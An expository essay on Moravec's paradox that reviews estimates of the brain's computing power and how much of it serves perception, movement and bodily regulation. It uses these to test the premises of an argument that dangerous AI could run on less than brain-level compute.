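# Moravec's paradox and the compute cost of abstract reasoning, perception and motor control

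## Moravec's paradox and the argument built on it

Moravec's paradox is the observation that it is relatively easy to make computers reason formally but very hard to make them see and move about, which small children do without effort. It is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that it is "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult level performance on intelligence tests" or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility.

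Some people infer from the paradox that a dangerous AI might run on far less hardware than a comparison with the whole brain would suggest. They suppose that most of the brain's computation goes to seeing, moving and regulating the body, and that a machine that only planned and did science could skip that work. The argument depends on several claims that do not follow from the paradox, so someone can accept the paradox and still reject the conclusion.

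Moravec had seen the difficulty firsthand with the Stanford Cart, a camera-carrying robot controlled by a mainframe computer. He wrote in *Mobile Robots* (1984) that the Cart moved one metre at a time and needed about fifteen minutes of calculation before each move. It took about five hours to cross a large room. Shakey, a robot of the same period at the Stanford Research Institute, had a planning program, STRIPS, that could work out how to push a block off a platform by fetching a ramp and driving up it. Shakey's vision program took about an hour to find the block and the ramp. By contrast, ordinary computers of the early 1980s added numbers more than a million times faster than a person.

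Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, had reached a similar view through work with children's blocks. In the late 1960s, he and Seymour Papert set out to build a robot that could stack them. *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* (1986), describes how the project took several years and hundreds of small programs. The difficulty surprised everyone, he explained, because "we're least aware of what our minds do best." In *Uncommon Sense*, another section, he compared building with blocks to two well-known early programs, one for logic (1956) and one for college calculus (1961). Neither program contained more than about a hundred facts, and most of those facts were similar to one another. A child building a toy house uses knowledge of shape, colour, space, time, support and balance, and also has to keep track of what she is doing.

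The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks put part of the blame on the researchers. In *Flesh and Machines* (2002), he wrote that early AI had taken intelligence to be whatever "highly educated male scientists found challenging", such as chess, and had left out tasks such as telling a coffee cup from a chair. Brooks instead built robots from layers of simple reflexes. One of them, Allen, had a layer for avoiding obstacles, another for wandering and another for exploring distant places. *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?* (Müller, 2007) traces these machines to what Brooks called the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world. Grounding is the tie between a symbol and the thing it stands for. The hypothesis goes well beyond Moravec's observation that perception is hard to build, because it makes contact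 with the world a condition of intelligence.

### The evolutionary explanation

Moravec attributed the pattern to natural selection, which has worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, but on abstract thought for perhaps less than 100,000. The old skills run efficiently and below awareness, so they feel easy. People do abstract thought clumsily and it feels like work, but a machine need not do it the same way. In the 1984 text he called deep thinking "little more than a parlor trick" that a few people learn against their natures. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) describes people doing sums as struggling to process one digit a second with tens of billions of neurons.

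A skill's age cannot be the whole explanation, because basic communication is very old and computers easily beat people at it when measured by information passed per second. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) therefore adds the condition that the skill must also have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction throughout that time. Being good at communicating brings little advantage in a species whose other members are bad at it, so selection on communication stayed weak until human culture began to develop rapidly. Vision and motor control meet both conditions, but the general reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too recent.

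Erdil also explains why the paradox surprises people. Strong selection on a trait leaves little variation in it. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as a neighbour's, while one mathematician may well be ten times as productive as another. People judge a skill's difficulty by how far the best performers exceed ordinary ones, so a skill at which nearly everyone is superb doesn't look hard. Chess therefore looks harder than language, and language harder than muscle control, but Erdil thinks the true order is the reverse. He proposes a wide gap between median and best performers, given equal training time, as a rough sign that AI will take over a task early.

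Erdil points out a weakness in this account. Extra time helps natural selection only if there were still better designs to find. His evidence that there were is the poor performance of present AI at the old skills, which is also what he wants to explain. He calls this a reason but not decisive evidence, which seems right.

### Units for comparing brains with machines

Compute is the amount of calculation a task takes, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication. Running compute is the rate of calculation needed to use a finished system, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Training compute is the total calculation used to produce the system, measured in FLOP. A system can have high training compute and low running compute, or the reverse.

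A neuron is a nerve cell, and a synapse is a junction across which one neuron signals to another. A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers in an artificial neural network, which training sets; it corresponds loosely to the strength of a synapse. Erdil's estimate for the brain puts these together. He takes about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, has each synapse fire between 1 and 100 times a second, and counts each firing as roughly one operation:

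10¹⁴ synapses × 1 to 100 firings per second = 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

One H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, has similar raw power. A person lives about a billion seconds by age 30, so the same estimate puts the brain's training compute at 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2000, Moravec scaled up from the retina to estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. All such estimates depend on what counts as one operation in a brain, and Erdil's range spans a factor of a hundred even with that choice fixed.

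### Three claims under one name

People use "Moravec's paradox" for at least three claims about seeing and moving: that these skills are hard to program, that they take a lot of compute to run, and that they take a lot of compute to learn. The three claims are often true together, but one can be true without the others.

Minsky's tower of blocks was hard to program. For example, the robot must not pull a block out of the tower to place it higher up. Once someone has written that rule, a computer can check it almost instantly. The researchers spent years finding out how many unstated rules like this the task contained, and making the robot's eye and hand reliable enough to follow them.

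For detecting edges in an image, by contrast, researchers had the ideas but lacked fast enough computers. By Moravec's count in 2000, a well-written program needs only a few hundred instructions per detection, but the retina makes ten million detections a second, and for decades the computers available to robot researchers ran only about one million instructions a second. In his essay *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec considered the view that computers were already fast enough and only conceptual problems remained. He found it plausible for reasoning but "preposterous for sensing".

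Object recognition is an example of a skill that takes a lot of compute to learn. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan recounts its history in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026). The scientific ideas behind deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, were largely in place in the 1980s, but performance rose sharply only around 2012, when researchers had begun to use graphics chips. A trained network of that generation labels a photograph in a fraction of a second, but training it took far more compute.

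Moravec wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold a billion years of experience of the world. Erdil points out that the human genome is far too small for this to be literally true. At one byte per synapse, the brain's connections would fill about 100 terabytes, while the genome holds well under a gigabyte. So evolution can have shaped the brain's layout, its learning rules and some instincts, but each person has to acquire nearly all the detail in those connections within one lifetime. If Erdil is right, evolution contributed to human vision mainly by making the brain very good at learning to see.

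The argument about dangerous AI depends on the claim about how much compute a skill takes to run. The number of years programmers needed to develop a skill doesn't show how many operations per second the finished program uses. Minsky's remarks are about programming, so they give the argument little support. Moravec's remarks support it more. He wrote in 1984 that computers failed at perception and control because "large fractions of the nervous system" carry out those functions efficiently.

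### The "thinnest veneer"

Moravec nevertheless gives only partial support to the view that reasoning can be separated from the rest of the brain. In *Mind Children*, he calls reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought, effective only because it is supported by" a much older, more powerful and mostly unconscious "sensorimotor knowledge". The thinness of the layer suggests that reasoning should take little compute to reproduce, but its dependence on sensorimotor knowledge suggests that it may not work alone. Both sides can quote him fairly, though he adds a little later that abstract thought is "not all that intrinsically difficult", which supports the first view.

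Moravec had long believed that sensorimotor knowledge supports reasoning. In an appendix to his doctoral thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980), he observed that the animals with anything like intelligence are nearly all large and mobile. Octopuses and squid have big brains and good eyes, while most other molluscs are nearly blind, slow-moving shellfish. He inferred that building robots that move through the world is a direct path to human-level AI. In 1984 he still thought this was the surest route, but he allowed that programs growing out of narrow problem-solving might also reach it, and he expected the two efforts to converge.

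Moravec's sentence leaves unclear which of two things "supported" means, and the difference matters a great deal for compute. Reasoning may need sensorimotor knowledge in order to develop. A child has spent months picking things up before she meets the word "heavy", as Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) note in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report from a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers. This kind of dependence would affect training, and a machine might get around it by learning from the records of people who had bodies. Alternatively, reasoning may use the sensory and motor circuits every time an adult thinks. Only in that case would the compute needed to run those circuits count towards the compute needed for reasoning.

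### Is the paradox a tested regularity?

Narayanan doubts that there is a pattern to explain. A proper test would score a fair sample of tasks for their difficulty to people and to machines and plot one score against the other, which he says nobody has done. Researchers study tasks such as football, which people find easy and machines do badly, because these are good tests of progress. They also work on tasks such as web search, which machines do well and people do badly, because these are useful. Hardly anyone discusses tasks that are easy for both, like judging how bright an image is or playing noughts and crosses, or tasks that seem hopeless for both, like picking hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts. A plot without those two groups will show that tasks easier for people are harder for machines, whatever the true relation is. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*,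 a short post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same argument and concludes that the two kinds of difficulty are not much related.

This objection succeeds against the popular slogan that whatever is hard for people is easy for computers. The best defence of the rest of the paradox is probably a comment under the LessWrong post. The commenter suggests that difficulty has many scales, such as one for object recognition and another for symbol manipulation, and that each scale covers many powers of ten. People occupy a narrow band on each. Someone might handle three symbols easily and thirty only with great strain, a difference of a single power of ten. Machines also have narrow bands, which shift as hardware and algorithms improve. Within any one scale, a task that is harder for people may well be harder for machines too, so human and machine difficulty are not generally opposed. The paradox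 then reduces to the claim that the human band is very high on the scale for vision and very low on the scale for symbols. This version doesn't need a fair sample of all tasks, because it is about how much calculation particular skills take, which one can check skill by skill.

Erdil also disagrees with the LessWrong post. He thinks brains and neural networks work on similar enough principles that tasks hard for one should tend to be hard for the other, but that natural selection favored some abilities over others in peculiar ways that obscure this correlation. Unlike most people who invoke the paradox, he made a forecast that others can check. In December 2024 he expected early automation of the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, arts such as novel-writing, and much remote management work. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated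 later. In October 2026 Zador and colleagues wrote that language models debug working code and solve open problems in mathematics, while the most capable robot in a typical home is still a vacuum cleaner. The order has held so far, but this is a weak test of the evolutionary theory. Language models were already writing code when Erdil made his list, and he gave plentiful training data as another reason for early automation. Far more code than plumbing is available to learn from, and that alone would predict much of the same order.

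Narayanan has another objection, which threatens the argument about dangerous AI more directly. Programs like STRIPS reasoned well only in small worlds with complete rules. Reasoning about open-ended matters takes common sense, which is supposed to be hard for machines, so he speculates that a machine may not be able to learn "abstract" reasoning as a separate skill, without the older machinery for perception and movement. He also offers rival explanations for the limits of AI reasoning. In legal argument, unlike chess, a machine doesn't get quick, accurate feedback on each attempt, and medicine is short of knowledge to reason from. If poor feedback is the limit, adding eyes, hands and the circuits behind them would not remove it, and lacking them does no special harm.

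### The argument in four premises

With these distinctions in place, the argument for cheap dangerous AI comes apart into four premises.

1. The share premise: most of the brain's computation serves perception, movement and bodily regulation.
2. The separability premise: planning and scientific reasoning can run without that computation.
3. The transfer premise: with mature algorithms, chips could do the remaining work at about the brain's cost or less.
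4. The sufficiency premise: planning and scientific reasoning are enough to make an AI dangerous, even without human-level perception or dexterity.

The conclusion is that an AI could be dangerous while running on far less compute than a whole brain uses. The arithmetic is short. Let B be the brain's running compute, s the share that goes to perception, movement and regulation, and k the cost of doing a piece of the remaining work on chips relative to its cost in the brain. The AI then needs about

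B × (1 − s) × k

If, for illustration only, B is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, s is 0.9 and k is 1, the estimate is 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a tenth of the brain's compute. If k is 10, the whole saving disappears. If separability fails, subtracting s is unjustified, however large it is. The sufficiency premise affects whether a machine of that size is anything to worry about, not the estimate itself.

The evolutionary explanation also bears on the value of k. Erdil argues that the brain must have important algorithmic advantages over present AI, since leading systems match or exceed it in compute and learn from far more data, yet are still not superhuman at everything. He expects those advantages to lie in the old, strongly selected skills. The brain may be inefficient at newer ones. Moravec's extreme case was arithmetic. He calculated in 1984 that a hundred-millionth of the brain's neurons, rewired as an adding circuit,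 could sum a thousand numbers a second. If scientific reasoning is a new skill like arithmetic, k could be well below 1. But if it relies on the old circuits whenever it runs, it also benefits from their efficiency, and k could be well above 1 for the same reason that vision takes a lot of compute to imitate. If reasoning is not separable from the old skills, the transfer premise may therefore fail too.

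The sum covers only the compute needed to run the system. Even if all four premises hold, training such a system could take far more than the 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP that Erdil allots to a human upbringing, and whoever trained it could then run many copies cheaply.

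## What Moravec's estimates say about the cost of seeing and of thinking

Moravec based his figure for the brain's running compute on the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Robot researchers had already written programs that did part of the retina's job, so he could compare tissue with machine directly. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) sets out the calculation. A million nerve fibres leave the retina, each carrying the signal from one small patch of the image. Moravec treated every signal as the detection of an edge or a movement, and he took the retina to process about ten images a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection, so matching the retina takes

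100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain, which is 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec assumed in this calculation that a cubic centimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic centimetre of retina, whatever the tissue is for. Because he applied the same rate to tissue for planning as to tissue for vision, the calculation can't show that thinking takes less computing than seeing.

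Moravec had measured the computing power needed only for seeing, and it rose steeply with the quality of the result. In thirty years of computer vision, 1 MIPS had been enough to track a white line and 100 MIPS enough to follow a road. Coarse three-dimensional awareness of a scene took about 1,000 MIPS, and finding objects in clutter took about 10,000. He had no data beyond that because computers were not powerful enough for anything more elaborate.

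### Volume or neurons?

The retina has about 100 million neurons and the brain about 100 billion, or 1,000 times as many. Scaling by neuron count therefore gives an estimate of 1 million MIPS for the brain, a hundredth of the estimate from scaling by volume.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, Sandberg and others, 1998), the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg estimated that the brain had between 10¹¹ and 10¹² neurons, making it 1,000 to 10,000 times larger than the retina. He concluded that Moravec's 100 million MIPS "may be one or two orders of magnitude too small". But multiplying Moravec's 1,000 MIPS for the retina by 1,000 to 10,000 gives 1 million to 10 million MIPS for the brain, so by Sandberg's numbers Moravec's figure would be 10 to 100 times too large.

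Sandberg also made a separate estimate, and that one does come out higher than Moravec's. He divided the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, into about 10⁸ columns of around 100 neurons each. He supposed that each column has links to 1 per cent of the others, and that each link carries 100 spikes a second. (A spike is the electrical pulse with which a neuron signals.) The sum is

10⁸ columns × 10⁶ links each × 100 spikes per second = 10¹⁶ spikes per second

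At one instruction per spike, that is 10¹⁰ MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Someone who thinks Moravec's estimate is too low can cite the columns but not the neuron count.

Moravec defended using volume instead of neuron count on evolutionary grounds. Natural selection could as easily have produced two small neurons as one twice the size, using the same materials and energy, so he expected it to maximize computing per unit of volume, regardless of the number of cells. One neuron with ten thousand synapses might do as much computing as fifty neurons with fifty synapses each. In the mid-1980s he had used neuron count, apparently with a multiplier of 10,000, and got 10¹³ operations per second. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) he explained that he switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

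That is a good reason to distrust a plain neuron count, especially as the cerebellum packs about 80 per cent of the brain's neurons into about 10 per cent of its volume. But volume is unreliable too, because much of it is long-distance wiring. The retina is also an odd sample, as Moravec acknowledged, and he said he would have used another structure if he had known of a convincing computer equivalent for one. The retina has to be thin enough for light to pass through. It may have evolved to be unusually tightly packed for that reason, which would make his figure for the brain too high, or better designs may have evolved where there was more room, which would make it too low.

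### What the retina does

The 1,000 MIPS figure is itself a more serious problem. An advantage of Moravec's method is that nobody needs to know what goes on inside a neuron, because the program only has to produce the same results as the tissue. When a commenter suggested that structures within each neuron might do a great deal of hidden computing, Moravec replied that his method would already account for it, "unless the retina provides results no one yet suspects".

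The retina does provide results that Moravec left out. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith reviews Moravec's estimate and points out that the retina can also anticipate motion, signal that something expected has failed to appear, and adapt to different lighting. Researchers have trained neural networks to predict the firing of the retina's output cells, and Carlsmith uses these networks to estimate 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's count. He is very unsure of these numbers and thinks the networks may well use many more operations than the job needs. The compute needed to match the retina is more uncertain than the multiplier that Moravec and Sandberg argued over.

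### Chess and arithmetic

Moravec also gave two figures that bear on thinking, and one is trillions of times larger than the other.

Moravec's larger estimate for thinking comes from chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used specialised chips that did the work of a 3-million-MIPS general-purpose computer. That is about 1/30 of the 100 million MIPS Moravec estimated for the whole brain. Kasparov played nearly as well as the machine, so Moravec suggested that a great player can apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of about 1/30. Moravec's smaller estimate is for following instructions in general, as someone does when working through a long sum. He put human ability at this below a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction per second.

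Moravec offered the chess figure as support for his retina estimate, because 1/30 seemed a plausible efficiency. The support is weak, because he got 1/30 by dividing Deep Blue's speed by the very estimate in question. If he had started from Sandberg's 10¹⁰ MIPS, he would have got about 1/3,000, and he could have called that plausible too, since brains did not evolve for chess. Nor does the comparison rule out the neuron-count estimate of 1 million MIPS, even though a brain of that capacity would have needed three times as much to do what Deep Blue did. Deep Blue ran through enormous numbers of moves, while *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) points out that even grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. A program with a better method might need far less than Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS, and nobody knows how much computing went on in Kasparov's head.

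Moravec's chess figure estimates how fast a machine must be to match a person, while his arithmetic figure estimates how well a person can stand in for a machine. With the right program, a computer can imitate any system of its own size or smaller, but a person can imitate a computer only by consciously carrying out its instructions one at a time. Deep Blue showed a milder version of the same gap, since its general-purpose speed was only about 1,000 MIPS, a three-thousandth of its speed at chess. A person's slow arithmetic therefore doesn't show that human reasoning takes little computation, just as the 1,000 MIPS figure doesn't show that Deep Blue's chess did.

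### Explicit steps and unconscious judgement

The steps of reasoning that people can report are few and slow, but choosing a good step may take a great deal of computing that they can't report. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is an example. Given any finite list of primes, multiplying them together and adding one gives a number that no prime on the list divides, so the list is missing at least one prime. A reader can check this in a minute, and a computer can check it in very few operations. But someone first had to think of multiplying the primes and adding one, out of everything one might do with a list of numbers.

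A chess grandmaster examines only a few moves. Most of the skill lies in choosing those moves and judging the positions they lead to, and players often can't explain how they do either.

The economist Robin Hanson objected that Moravec's evidence came from fields such as chess and speech recognition, which many AI researchers already thought were limited by computer speed. Those researchers had chosen to work on other problems, where they believed that programs lacked knowledge. Moravec answered that the founders of AI had made "a giant mistake" in trying to reach full intelligence from the conscious surface of thought. He wrote that most intuition is unconscious and "requires Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". One teraop is a trillion operations per second.

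He gave no calculation for this. His estimate for the whole brain is 100 teraops, so "teraops" might mean a hundredth of the brain's computing or most of it. Even the low reading is more than a trillion times the arithmetic figure, so Moravec's remark about sums should not count as his estimate of how much computing reasoning requires. A machine that did science would have to choose hypotheses and experiments, and he thought people need teraops to make those choices.

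### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister have measured the slowness of human behaviour much more carefully. They express it in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or two words a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit on average. So the typist's rate is

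2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Zheng and Meister use blindfold speedcubing to separate perception from movement, because a competitor inspects a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and a recent record holder inspected it for about 5.5 seconds, which comes to roughly 12 bits per second. The holder of a memory record studied a shuffled deck of cards for under 13 seconds and recalled its order five minutes later, a rate of about 18 bits per second. Across all the activities Zheng and Meister survey, the rates run from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. They use 10 as a round number for the whole range.

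The rate covers only differences that matter to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain implants, explains that pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, but pressing the same key slightly harder doesn't.

Zheng and Meister estimate the eye's input from its cone cells, which respond to light. One cone can transmit about 270 bits per second, and an eye has 6 million cones, so the total is about 1.6 billion bits per second, roughly a hundred million times the typist's output. The gap is smaller at the optic nerve, which has a million fibres. Each fibre can carry about 50 spikes a second at 2 bits per spike, so the whole nerve can carry about 100 million bits per second. Circuits in the retina therefore compress the signal more than tenfold before it leaves the eye.

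Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University who published a reply to the paper with J. Andrew Pruszynski, told The New York Times (2024) that the count leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them, he said, would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. His objection matters here because Moravec's paradox is about skills like balance and walking. The figure of 10 bits per second describes what people deliberately do with their bodies and omits most of the control that makes those actions possible.

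### Whether slow output means little computation

Even if conscious thought delivers only 10 bits per second, a machine may need a lot of compute to think, because a short answer can take a long calculation. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so choosing one conveys at most about 5 bits. If Deep Blue spent a minute on the choice, it did the equivalent of nearly 2 × 10¹⁴ instructions to produce those 5 bits.

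The same inference would also imply that seeing takes little compute. A network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories produces only 10 bits per image. EfficientNet-B2, an efficient network of this kind, uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image, or 100 million operations per bit. Zheng and Meister found similar output rates for perception, movement and memory. Seeing and thinking both have low output rates, so a low rate can't explain why thinking takes less compute than seeing.

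Zheng and Meister have a better argument that thinking may need few neurons, based on the size of circuits that are known to work. One model of decision-making has only 2,000 simulated neurons, yet it reproduces many results from experiments on perception in macaques. Hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. A fruit fly uses fewer than 200,000 neurons to fly, find food, court and fight. The human prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, has enough neurons for about 5,000 flies. Zheng and Meister say they know of no convincing explanation of why the "inner brain", their term for the parts of the brain that turn filtered information into decisions, needs billions of neurons.

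The small circuits show that making a choice takes little computation once the options are laid out. The macaques chose among a few options that the experimenters provided, but a scientist has to come up with the options, which the 2,000-neuron model does not do. Neurons also use a lot of energy, so natural selection would probably have removed billions of them if they did little. Zheng and Meister suspect that the experiments, in which a mouse typically chooses over and over between the same two stimuli, are too simple to show what the inner brain does. In ordinary life people switch constantly among brief tasks, and making tea alone involves 45 of them. Perhaps the neurons are needed to route information for thousands of such tasks. Zheng and Meister call a version of this idea very speculative. If it is right, the inner brain does a lot of computation even though its output is slow.

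Zheng and Meister's figure challenges Moravec's "Terabytes" more directly. Someone who took in 10 bits every second for a hundred years, without sleeping, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes, and the genome adds less than one more. They estimate that the brain's synapses could hold about 50 terabytes, ten thousand times as much. Erdil relied on a lifetime of learning to supply the detail that the genome can't hold. If Zheng and Meister are right, a lifetime is too short to supply it, and most of the synapses' capacity must go to redundancy or inefficient storage.

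One objection is that people learn a great deal that they can't recite. Zheng and Meister answer it with an experiment in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes. The kittens' brains adapted to a world where most orientations were missing, but that amounts to learning only about 2 bits. This is weak evidence about learning in general, because the mix of orientations in a scene is very simple, and learning to tell thousands of faces or chess positions apart could take far more bits. Nobody has shown whether expert intuition needs the terabytes Moravec estimated or would fit on a memory stick.

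### Carlsmith's range for the whole brain

Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts and asked how much compute would be enough to run a system that matches the brain at any cognitive task. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough to build such a bridge, though a better design might need fewer.

He puts most weight on counting signals between cells. He takes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and supposes that a spike arrives at each one between 0.1 and 1 times a second:

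10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals per second

Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike arriving at a synapse gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith also allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of 10¹¹ neurons to determine whether it fires, which gives the same range. He expects learning to fit within that range too, and the brain's other kinds of signal to add little, mostly because they are slower or less precise. Some evidence points higher, such as a very detailed neural-network model of a single neuron that would imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

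His other main method, like Moravec's, is to scale up from something machines can already do. The multiplier from the retina to the whole brain is between 10³ and 10⁶, depending on whether one scales by neurons, volume, energy or something else. Using Moravec's count for the retina gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain, while using the neural networks gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰.

Carlsmith also makes an estimate from the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. People recognise about ten images a second, and EfficientNet-B2 running at that speed needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. To scale this up to the whole brain, he has to guess how much of the brain does a comparable job and how much more compute the network would need to see as well as a person. His middle guesses are 1 per cent of the visual cortex and 100 times more compute. Since the visual cortex holds 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons,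 these guesses imply 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. He describes them as "very made-up", and he needs them because nobody knows how to separate one visual task from everything else the visual cortex does.

Carlsmith uses physics as a rough check. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as the Landauer limit, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP/s. He thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more than this, though the figure isn't a strict ceiling because the brain need not work with such operations.

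| Estimate | Method | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, early 1970s | switching operations in the brain | 10¹² |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | retina, scaled by neurons | 10¹³ |
| Moravec, 1998 | retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ |
| Sandberg, 1998 | spikes between cortical columns | 10¹⁶ |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | spikes arriving at synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | networks that imitate the retina | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
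| Erdil, 2024 | synapses firing | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ |

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain, given the right software. He gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. None of his methods gives a separate estimate for thinking, because he either counts signals regardless of their purpose or scales up from vision. His preferred range also spans a factor of 10,000, whereas leaving out even nine-tenths of the brain would lower an estimate only tenfold.

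### What later estimates have changed

Later work has changed the central estimate very little. For example, Erdil's range lies inside Carlsmith's. *Brain Efficiency*, a LessWrong post, argues that 1,000 graphics chips could already run 1,000 copies of a brain-sized network, at about a kilowatt each, and that the missing piece is knowledge of the brain's algorithms.

In *How does the brain do more with less energy?*, Wang (2026) describes a computer model by Jinxuan Ma and Wanlin Guo that packs digital neurons into the arrangement that uses the least energy. In *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* (2026), Ma and Guo estimate that the Landauer limit, the theoretical minimum, for the brain's information processing is about 2.4 watts. The brain spends about 3 watts on computing and communication, so by their reckoning it is 79 per cent efficient, while computers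 use about a billion times their own minimum.

The conversion behind Carlsmith's check equates 2.4 watts with erasing nearly 10²¹ bits a second. Ma and Guo get such a high number because they treat each new stretch of a neuron's changing voltage as erasing the one before. A machine would have to match that number only if all this detail affected what the brain can do. Carlsmith counts only what affects the signals that cells send each other, which seems the better rule for estimating what a machine needs. Ma and Guo call their limit a rough reference.

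Hardware has changed much more than the estimates. In 2020 a chip costing about $10,000 performed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which equals Moravec's figure for the brain, and the H100 now reaches the middle of Erdil's range. But memory may limit such a machine more than speed does. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all its synapses. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

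## How much of the brain serves perception, movement and bodily regulation

The share premise is that most of the brain's running compute goes to perception, movement and bodily regulation. Estimates of that compute cover the whole brain, and nobody has measured the share for these functions separately. The best available substitute is the share of brain tissue that serves them, which researchers have measured. That share is roughly half by mass, cortical surface or synapses. By neuron count, it could be anywhere from a third to nine-tenths, mainly because neuroscientists disagree about what the cerebellum does.

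### Counting neurons

In *Equal Numbers of Neuronal and Nonneuronal Cells* (2009), Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues counted the cells in four human brains and found an average of 86 billion neurons. About 69 billion were in the cerebellum, the tightly folded structure beneath the back of the cortex. The cortex had 16 billion, and the rest of the brain had fewer than 1 billion.

Neurons are packed much more densely in some parts of the brain than in others, so a few samples of solid tissue can be misleading. The team avoided this problem by turning the tissue into a liquid, a method called the isotropic fractionator. *All brains are made of this* describes how a detergent solution breaks open the cells but leaves their nuclei whole. Shaking the liquid spreads the nuclei evenly, so a small sample represents the whole. Researchers then dye the nuclei, count those in a sample under a microscope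 and scale up, as *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* explains. A second stain marks NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of neurons, to show what fraction of the cells are neurons.

The NeuN stain misses a few kinds of neuron, such as the Purkinje cells that carry the output of the cerebellum's outer layer, but these are too rare to change the total. Other researchers have checked the method against stereology, which involves counting cells in sampled slices and keeps the anatomy intact. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* concludes that the 2009 figures for the brain without its cerebellum are within the normal range, and that the method gives reliable totals if the stain identifies cells correctly.

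The brain's total number of neurons is still disputed. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that the figure of 86 billion comes from four men aged 50 to 71. With so few brains, the average for all men could plausibly lie between 73 and 99 billion. Roberto Lent's group later used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84 and found an average of 67 billion. The highest count among the women was 72 billion and the lowest among the men was 79 billion, and Goriely finds that neither age, sex nor brain weight clearly explains the gap. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the original figure and stressed how difficult it is to study human brains after death, but also advised caution in using the numbers.

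The share premise depends more on the proportions of neurons in each region than on the total, and the proportions vary much less between counts. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, cites counts by other methods of 21 to 26 billion neurons in the cortex and 101 billion in the cerebellum. By those counts, the cerebellum holds 80 to 83 per cent of the neurons, compared with 80 per cent in the 2009 study.

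### Bodily regulation

The brainstem controls breathing and heart rate, and the hypothalamus controls temperature, hunger and many hormones. Both are in the part of the brain outside the cerebral cortex and cerebellum, which holds fewer than 1 billion neurons and makes up about 8 per cent of the brain's mass (120 grams out of 1,500). This part also includes the thalamus, which relays signals to and from the cortex, and the striatum, which helps select actions. Even if all its neurons regulated the body, they would make up only about 1 per cent of the brain's total.

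Bodily regulation therefore adds little to the share of the brain that serves perception and movement. A machine with no heart or hormones to regulate would avoid only a small part of the brain's work, so any large saving would have to come almost entirely from perception and movement.

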